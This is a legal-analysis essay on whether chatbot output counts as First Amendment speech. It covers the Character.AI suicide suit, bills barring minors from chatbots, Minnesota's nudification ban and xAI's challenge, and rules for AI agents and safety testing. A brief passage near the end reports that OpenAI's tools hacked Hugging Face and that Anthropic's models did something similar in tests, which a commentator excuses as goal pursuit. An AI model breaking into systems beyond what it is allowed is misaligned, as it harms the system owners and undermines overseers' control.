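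Without relying on the First Amendment, the four argue that suicide has many causes, so a chatbot's connection to a death is usually too remote for the law to treat the chatbot as the cause, even if the death wouldn't have happened without it. They point to warning signs in the complaint and press reports, including anxiety, lost sleep and withdrawal from teachers and classmates, and note that the app had cut off earlier conversations about suicide.

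A chatbot company could make this argument even if output had no constitutional protection. The argument would depend heavily on evidence. Tort law doesn't require a defendant to be the only cause of an injury, and while Sewell's troubles could offer another explanation for his death, they could also have made him more vulnerable to the app. Techdirt's description of chatbots as broad, general-purpose tools also doesn't fit a companion app well. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to show that the company had created a foreseeable risk.

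Miers did address the speech question in July 2025, in a Techdirt article with Kerry Smith, a law student. They wrote that a federal judge had "concluded" that Character.AI's outputs don't qualify as protected speech, which overstates the order. Their larger worry, which has more merit, was that lawmakers who can't ban a message will ban the method of making it. Their example was the animated series *South Park*, which had just used AI to depict a naked Donald Trump.

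### Whose words are they?

The best argument against protecting chatbot output is that no human chose the words. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when a chatbot produces a sentence, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. TLPC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Colorado, made a similar argument to Conway. It said that a model generates text by applying statistical methods to its training data, without human intent, and that copyright law already denies protection to works no human created.

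The comparison with copyright is weak. Copyright rewards authors, so it makes sense to ask whether a work has one. The First Amendment also protects people's access to things nobody can own, such as facts. For example, a state can't forbid a newspaper to print a temperature reading just because a thermometer produced it.

The point about human choice is harder to answer. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reply that a chatbot's makers, the people who use it to speak and the people who read its output all have rights at stake. They think the users' rights probably matter more than the makers'.

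CDT and EFF begin their argument for the makers with ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum programmed in the 1960s. He wrote rules for its replies, so that a mention of "my mother" led to a question about other family members, but he couldn't predict everything it would say. Today's developers have less control over particular sentences, but they hire people to rate a model's answers. They could tell those raters to favor formal language, or to reward criticism of abortion and mark down information about how to get one. As an example of people choosing a chatbot's message, the groups say that programmers at X had instructed its chatbot to raise claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which it did even in reply to unrelated questions.

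Other examples in the brief are less convincing. CDT and EFF say that when image-classification tools rate pictures of women as more sexual than comparable pictures of men, the bias reflects expressive choices, even if it was unconscious, but an unconscious bias is hardly a choice. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, takes the middle view that some of what developers do to create a chatbot is expressive and some isn't. That seems more accurate than treating every output as the company's speech or none of them. It is awkward for companies, though, because the outputs that are most plausibly a developer's expression are the ones it deliberately brought about, and it is also fairest to hold the developer responsible for those. As FIRE noted, Garcia's complaint itself described the Characters' messages as the defendants' words.

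It is easy to see users as the speakers when they ask a chatbot for a polite email to a noisy neighbor and send it. CDT and EFF extend this argument to people who steer a chatbot without realizing it, such as a journalist who was astonished when his own prompts led Microsoft's chatbot to act out secret desires. They say that a user who describes being in distress may also be implicitly directing the chatbot to offer help. The argument fits Sewell poorly. The boy believed that the Character was real, according to the complaint, so he wasn't using its answers to express himself.

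Readers' claim to chatbot output doesn't depend on finding an author. CDT and EFF argue that protection depends on whether the recipient has a right to the information, not on whether the information is "inherently" expressive or its source has rights of its own. No Supreme Court decision goes quite that far. But a student who asks a chatbot how a bill becomes law wants the same information she would look for in an encyclopedia, and a state that blocked either one would interfere with her learning in the same way.

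A simpler objection is that rights belong to people, and a chatbot isn't a person. The two sides agree on this more than it appears. FIRE says it knows of no case in which anyone has claimed First Amendment rights for an AI system. Conway made the point in a footnote, citing a 1983 decision about a talking cat in Augusta, Georgia, whose owners objected to buying a business license. The appeals court said the cat was not a "person" with rights under the Bill of Rights. It still considered the owners' own free-speech claim, and defenders of chatbot output want judges to do the same for developers and users.

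### What a government could forbid

The practical argument for protection is that without it, officials could control what chatbots say. EFF warns that the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. FIRE asks whether the government could make every AI system omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, or whether incumbents could stop chatbots from drafting their challengers' campaign materials. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that protecting AI speech has better results than letting the government decide what AI may say.

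FIRE goes too far in saying that such power would have no constitutional limit. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court explained that a government may ban libel, which is unprotected, but may not ban only the libel that criticizes the government. By similar reasoning, the Court said, a city can punish flag burning under a general rule against outdoor fires but not under a rule against dishonoring the flag. A judge could use that principle against a ban on chatbots that mock the president, although it is uncertain how it would apply if nobody counted as expressing anything. The principle would help less against a law that barred chatbots from discussing abortion or vaccines at all. If output isn't speech, the state might need only a rational reason for such a law, and it could probably find one.

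FIRE also argues that denying protection would create a contradiction in defamation law. Several people have sued AI companies over false statements by chatbots, and FIRE reasons that a statement that isn't speech can't defame anyone. But a court could treat an output as a "statement" in a libel case without giving it constitutional protection. FIRE's other example, a 2024 decision blocking a California law on election deepfakes, also offers limited support, because the plaintiff was a person who had made and posted a video himself.

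The court could have treated the chatbot's output as protected speech without necessarily ending Garcia's suit. FIRE thought that protection might defeat her whole case, but CDT and EFF said it would neither rule out liability nor settle which test courts should apply. EFF says that the First Amendment requires regulations to be tailored to the harm, which leaves room for suits over a product that deceives children or fails to respond to signs of danger.

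Courts are still working on both parts of the problem. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose considered a question close to Barrett's, though it concerned platforms' choices rather than chatbots' words. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), the court protected decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it, a result the site called "so bad that it requires a discussion". If other judges accept that distinction, AI companies will find it harder to base their case on editorial choice and will have to rely more on their users' rights.

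Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a victim of a mass shooting at Florida State University has urged a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defense in her suit. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Her claim is closer to the one over the manual for hit men than to Garcia's, so the court could rule for her without deciding whether a chatbot's words are speech.

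## What Techdirt's view means for AI laws and lawsuits

Legislators are trying to regulate chatbots before the courts decide whether chatbot output is speech. State lawmakers have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Many of the bills borrow age checks, content restrictions and bans from earlier proposals about social media. If chatbot output is protected speech, the bans are the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

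### Keeping minors off chatbots

Jung's March 2026 Techdirt article argues against banning minors from AI chatbots. His main example is the GUARD Act, a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would make AI companies keep everyone under 18 off chatbots that produce "new expressive content" in reply to open-ended prompts. Legislators in Virginia and Oklahoma introduced similar bills in early 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already vetoed one, saying that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely.

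Jung starts from minors' own right to receive information. A ban keeps teenagers from reading what the chatbot would have written, so he counts it as a regulation of speech. Most of that speech is protected, since teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork, news and fun. He considers only one unprotected category relevant, material that is obscene for minors. He accepts that sexually explicit output probably falls into it, but the bills block everything else as well.

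He then argues that the bills are content-based. The GUARD Act singles out chatbots capable of friendship, companionship or "therapeutic communication". Oklahoma's bill covers those that invite emotional attachment, even if they also provide information, and Virginia's covers those that can offer therapy. He therefore expects courts to apply strict scrutiny. He concedes that protecting minors from obscene output is arguably a compelling interest, but says lawmakers could pursue it by requiring parental controls, or safeguards that stop a model from having sexually explicit conversations with young users. Those measures would restrict less speech, so he concludes that the bans would fail.

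The passages Jung quotes from the GUARD Act are hard to reconcile, because one describes nearly every modern chatbot and the other describes companions. The government could call a ban on every chatbot content-neutral, since it would apply whatever the topic. A ban on companions looks more content-based, but it would weaken Jung's point about lost information, because a teenager could still use an ordinary chatbot for homework.

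He doesn't mention *Paxton*, although a reader raised it in the comments. The Texas law in that case applies to websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, that a state may therefore demand proof of age, and that the check burdens adults only incidentally. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which doesn't require a state to choose the least restrictive means. If a court applied the same standard to a chatbot law, the availability of parental controls would no longer decide the case.

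*Paxton* would probably support an age check before sexual role-play, but it gives little support to a law that also bars sixteen-year-olds from using a chatbot to learn algebra. A ban that broad might fail even under intermediate scrutiny. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court assumed that a law barring registered sex offenders from social media was content-neutral, but still struck it down because it restricted far more speech than the state's purpose required.

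Companion apps that avoid sex but encourage dependence are a harder case. Jung's filter for explicit conversations wouldn't help a fourteen-year-old who has fallen in love with a character. A less restrictive measure also has to work about as well as the one it replaces, and a state could quote Techdirt contributor Miers, who acknowledges that determined users still get around chatbots' safeguards. But the state would have to show that a ban works better, which isn't obvious when teenagers can lie about their age.

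In August 2026, a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some about chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. They compete with a package already passed by the House that several senators called "toothless". Ambrose recommends parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards, much as Jung does. If lawmakers settle on those measures, most of Jung's objection no longer applies.

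### Minnesota's nudification ban

In his July 2026 Techdirt article on Minnesota's law, Masnick defends the right to offer apps that undress people in photographs, but he first says that people should shun the apps and those who use them. He says the same of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for putting people, including children, in bathing suits. But he argues that an unconstitutional law won't make shunning these tools the norm and will let Musk pose as a First Amendment martyr. In September he added on Techdirt that if a higher court strikes the law down, people may wrongly conclude that the courts have approved the apps.

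Minnesota's law, *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" an image or doing it for them. To nudify is to alter or generate an image so that it realistically shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original didn't show. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The law exempts software that requires substantial technical or artistic skill, so a skilled user could presumably still make the same picture in a photo editor.

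Masnick mainly objects that the new law lacks the exemptions and the limits based on consent and intent that got the state's earlier intimate-image law upheld in 2020. In a filing he quotes, xAI makes the same comparison and adds that the ban covers images nobody shares and offers no safe harbor to companies that police misuse. The law's definition of "intimate parts," taken from the state's sex-crimes code, includes the inner thigh. Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator, points out that if she uploaded a photo of herself in a sundress and asked to see herself in a bikini, Grok would break the law by complying.

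Of these omissions, the missing consent requirement is the hardest to defend, because the legislature could have added one without weakening the protection for victims. It had stronger reasons to cover images that nobody has shared. Three women testified that a man they trusted had used their photographs, and those of dozens of others, to make fake sexual images, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). One of the three women doesn't know where the images are now. A law that required proof of sharing might help her too late or not at all.

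xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. The state replied that the company has no speech of its own at stake, since xAI calls its image generator, Grok Imagine, a "tool" and describes the output as images that "users create". Nor, the state argued, can xAI assert its users' rights, because it bans users who nudify people and has even taken some to court. But Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights in *Garcia*, and xAI could say that it is defending a different group of users, those like Tewson who want lawful pictures.

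The state also argues that the law regulates what a tool does, not what anyone expresses. It cites *Corley* and a 2026 appeals decision about code for 3D-printed guns, and borrows another court's comparison with lock picks. The comparison is weak because this tool's function is to make a picture, and someone has to look at the picture to tell whether Grok broke the law. The state answers that the law treats a nudified politician and a nudified pop star alike. That is a good reply to a charge of viewpoint discrimination, but a law can be content-based solely because of the subject matter it regulates.

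The exemption for skilled work supports the state's claim that the real concern is that anyone can now make these images in seconds, without training. But if a court applied strict scrutiny, xAI could object that the law permits the same injury when inflicting it takes more effort.

The state's best argument is that xAI is challenging the whole law before anyone has enforced it. Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, the company has to show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional compared with the legitimate ones. The state can point to many legitimate ones. Its memorandum quotes an estimate that an AI tool on one social media site produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of them of children. Masnick is probably right that the law as written would fail strict scrutiny, but it is less clear that a court would strike down all of it rather than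 wait for a case about a bikini picture made with consent.

The rulings so far have depended on timing. Judge Donovan Frank refused in September to block the law, finding that xAI had waited too long and hadn't shown irreparable harm. Masnick considers three months a normal amount of time to prepare a constitutional case, and he says Frank misapplied a precedent in which the challengers had waited six years. The state noted that the governor signed a ban on prediction markets later in the same month as this law, and that the ban's opponents sued early enough to get a ruling before August.

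On October 2, the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the nudification law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). Judges normally consider who is likely to win before granting such an order, so the order is a good sign for xAI, but it doesn't settle whether the law regulates speech.

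### Lawsuits over what chatbots say

The threat of damages can keep a chatbot from discussing a subject as effectively as a ban can. In her May 2026 article, Miers argues that liability for failing to prevent suicides leaves companies with few good options. A chatbot could stop engaging when someone mentions a mental health problem, which might make that person feel beyond help. It could offer only a hotline number, which some people find cold or dismissive. The company could call the police, but fear of that keeps many people from asking for help. Miers thinks companies may eventually decide that these conversations aren't worth the legal risk. She says social media companies responded to similar pressure by making discussion of suicide harder to find.

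Her evidence for the value of these conversations is limited. She cites a study in which one in eight young people had turned to chatbots for mental health support, and more than 90% of those who did found it helpful. The answers are self-reported, and a survey can't include anyone who died. She also acknowledges that new legislation doesn't seem to have stopped Google and OpenAI from improving their models, which is what supporters of regulation would predict.

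Her stronger example is a smaller company, Nomi, which makes AI companions and keeps them in character during a crisis because users trust the character. California now requires chatbots to break character, so Nomi may have to change its product or leave the market. Whether or not California is right about what helps, it is deciding how a chatbot should talk to someone in distress, which is much closer to regulating speech than requiring an age check is.

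Plaintiffs answer that they are suing over a defective product, which doesn't require punishing any idea. Conway accepted a version of this argument when she separated the design of the Character.AI app from the ideas expressed in it. Masnick distrusts the approach. Writing in April 2026 about verdicts against Meta and YouTube, he complained that lawyers had relabeled editorial decisions as "product design defects".

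One way to tell whether a suit is about speech is to ask what the company would have had to change to avoid it. Adding an alert to parents would not change a character's words. But if the company would have had to make the character say something different, the suit is about speech, however the complaint describes it. The plaintiff might still win, as some plaintiffs have over words in print, but the court would have to consider the First Amendment.

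Miers also worries that critics treat every safety improvement as an admission that the earlier version was unsafe. The federal rules of evidence already limit this by generally barring plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove an earlier defect.

A company can also be held liable when a court treats AI output as the company's own speech. In July 2026, Glyn Moody reported on Techdirt that a Munich court had held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had connected two Munich publishers to scams, apparently after confusing them with other companies. None of the sources Google linked to made that connection, so the court treated the claims as Google's own statements and temporarily barred it from repeating them. Google argued that users could check the results for themselves, but the court didn't think they should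 have to. It gave little weight to free speech, describing an AI's opinion as "the result of an algorithm" and the service as mainly a business activity. Google said it would appeal.

An American AI company that persuades a court that its chatbot's words are the company's own speech would gain the protections of *Sullivan*, but would find it much harder to use Section 230 as a defense. That federal law protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, but not for their own. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect them.

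Glyn Moody also quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who thinks that rulings like the German one could make many AI agents unprofitable. Schneier is content with that because he thinks a company unwilling to stand behind its agents' statements doesn't deserve customers.

### Agents and safety rules

AI agents also take actions, not just make statements. Perplexity's agent, for example, shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued under computer-hacking laws and won an order blocking the agent, but a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the order in August 2026. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Masnick explains in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) that the judges treated the agent as a tool that a person uses to access the servers, and that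 the difficulty is working out which person. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The case depended on the wording of a hacking statute, so it doesn't establish that an agent's acts are speech. But treating an agent as someone's tool fits Techdirt's general position, which relies on the rights of people, not machines. An agent that reads product pages for a shopper resembles the screen reader in Gellis's argument about training, but buying the shoes is a transaction, even though the agent does it by sending text. The Supreme Court held in *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949) that people can't claim protection for an illegal course of conduct just because they carried out part of it with words.

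Masnick wrote on Techdirt soon after OpenAI's tools had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had admitted that its models did something similar during tests. He argues that the systems hadn't really gone rogue, because they were pursuing the goals people had set for them. A law against such break-ins would raise little First Amendment difficulty, because it would punish the intrusion regardless of what the code expressed.

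Many agents will both help people speak and make purchases for them. If a legislature barred agents from posting about elections, a court should treat the rule much like a ban on chatbots that discuss elections, because the agent is helping someone speak. A rule requiring an agent to get its user's approval before spending more than $100 would instead regulate purchases.

The same distinction applies to safety testing. A requirement to test whether a model can break into computer networks governs how a company develops a product, and a free-speech challenge to it would probably fail. A challenge would be stronger if officials could block a model's release because of what it might tell people, since that kind of advance control over publication troubled the judges in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case. Tests that require a company to judge speech are also legally vulnerable. In *NetChoice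 v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online services assess whether their designs might expose children to harmful content. The court reasoned that the state was making companies give opinions about speech and pushing them to censor it.

Disclosure rules are more likely to survive a legal challenge when they call for plain facts. A rule requiring companies to tell users they are talking to a machine would probably qualify for the less strict test that courts apply to factual disclosures in commercial speech. A duty to explain how a model handles "misinformation" probably wouldn't qualify, because people disagree about what counts as misinformation.

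Watermarks are harder to classify. In an August 2026 Techdirt post, Masnick criticized the European Union's rule on marking AI-generated content, after Anthropic explained how it would watermark text. The method slightly biases which word the model picks next, leaving a pattern that software can detect. Masnick thinks the rule addresses a threat that never really materialized and will mostly burden people who use AI properly. His objection is about policy, but an American version of the rule would raise a constitutional question, because the government would be influencing which words the model produces. A court might accept a watermark as disclosure of the simple fact that a machine wrote the text, though that fact is less simple when someone writes an essay and has a chatbot polish the grammar.
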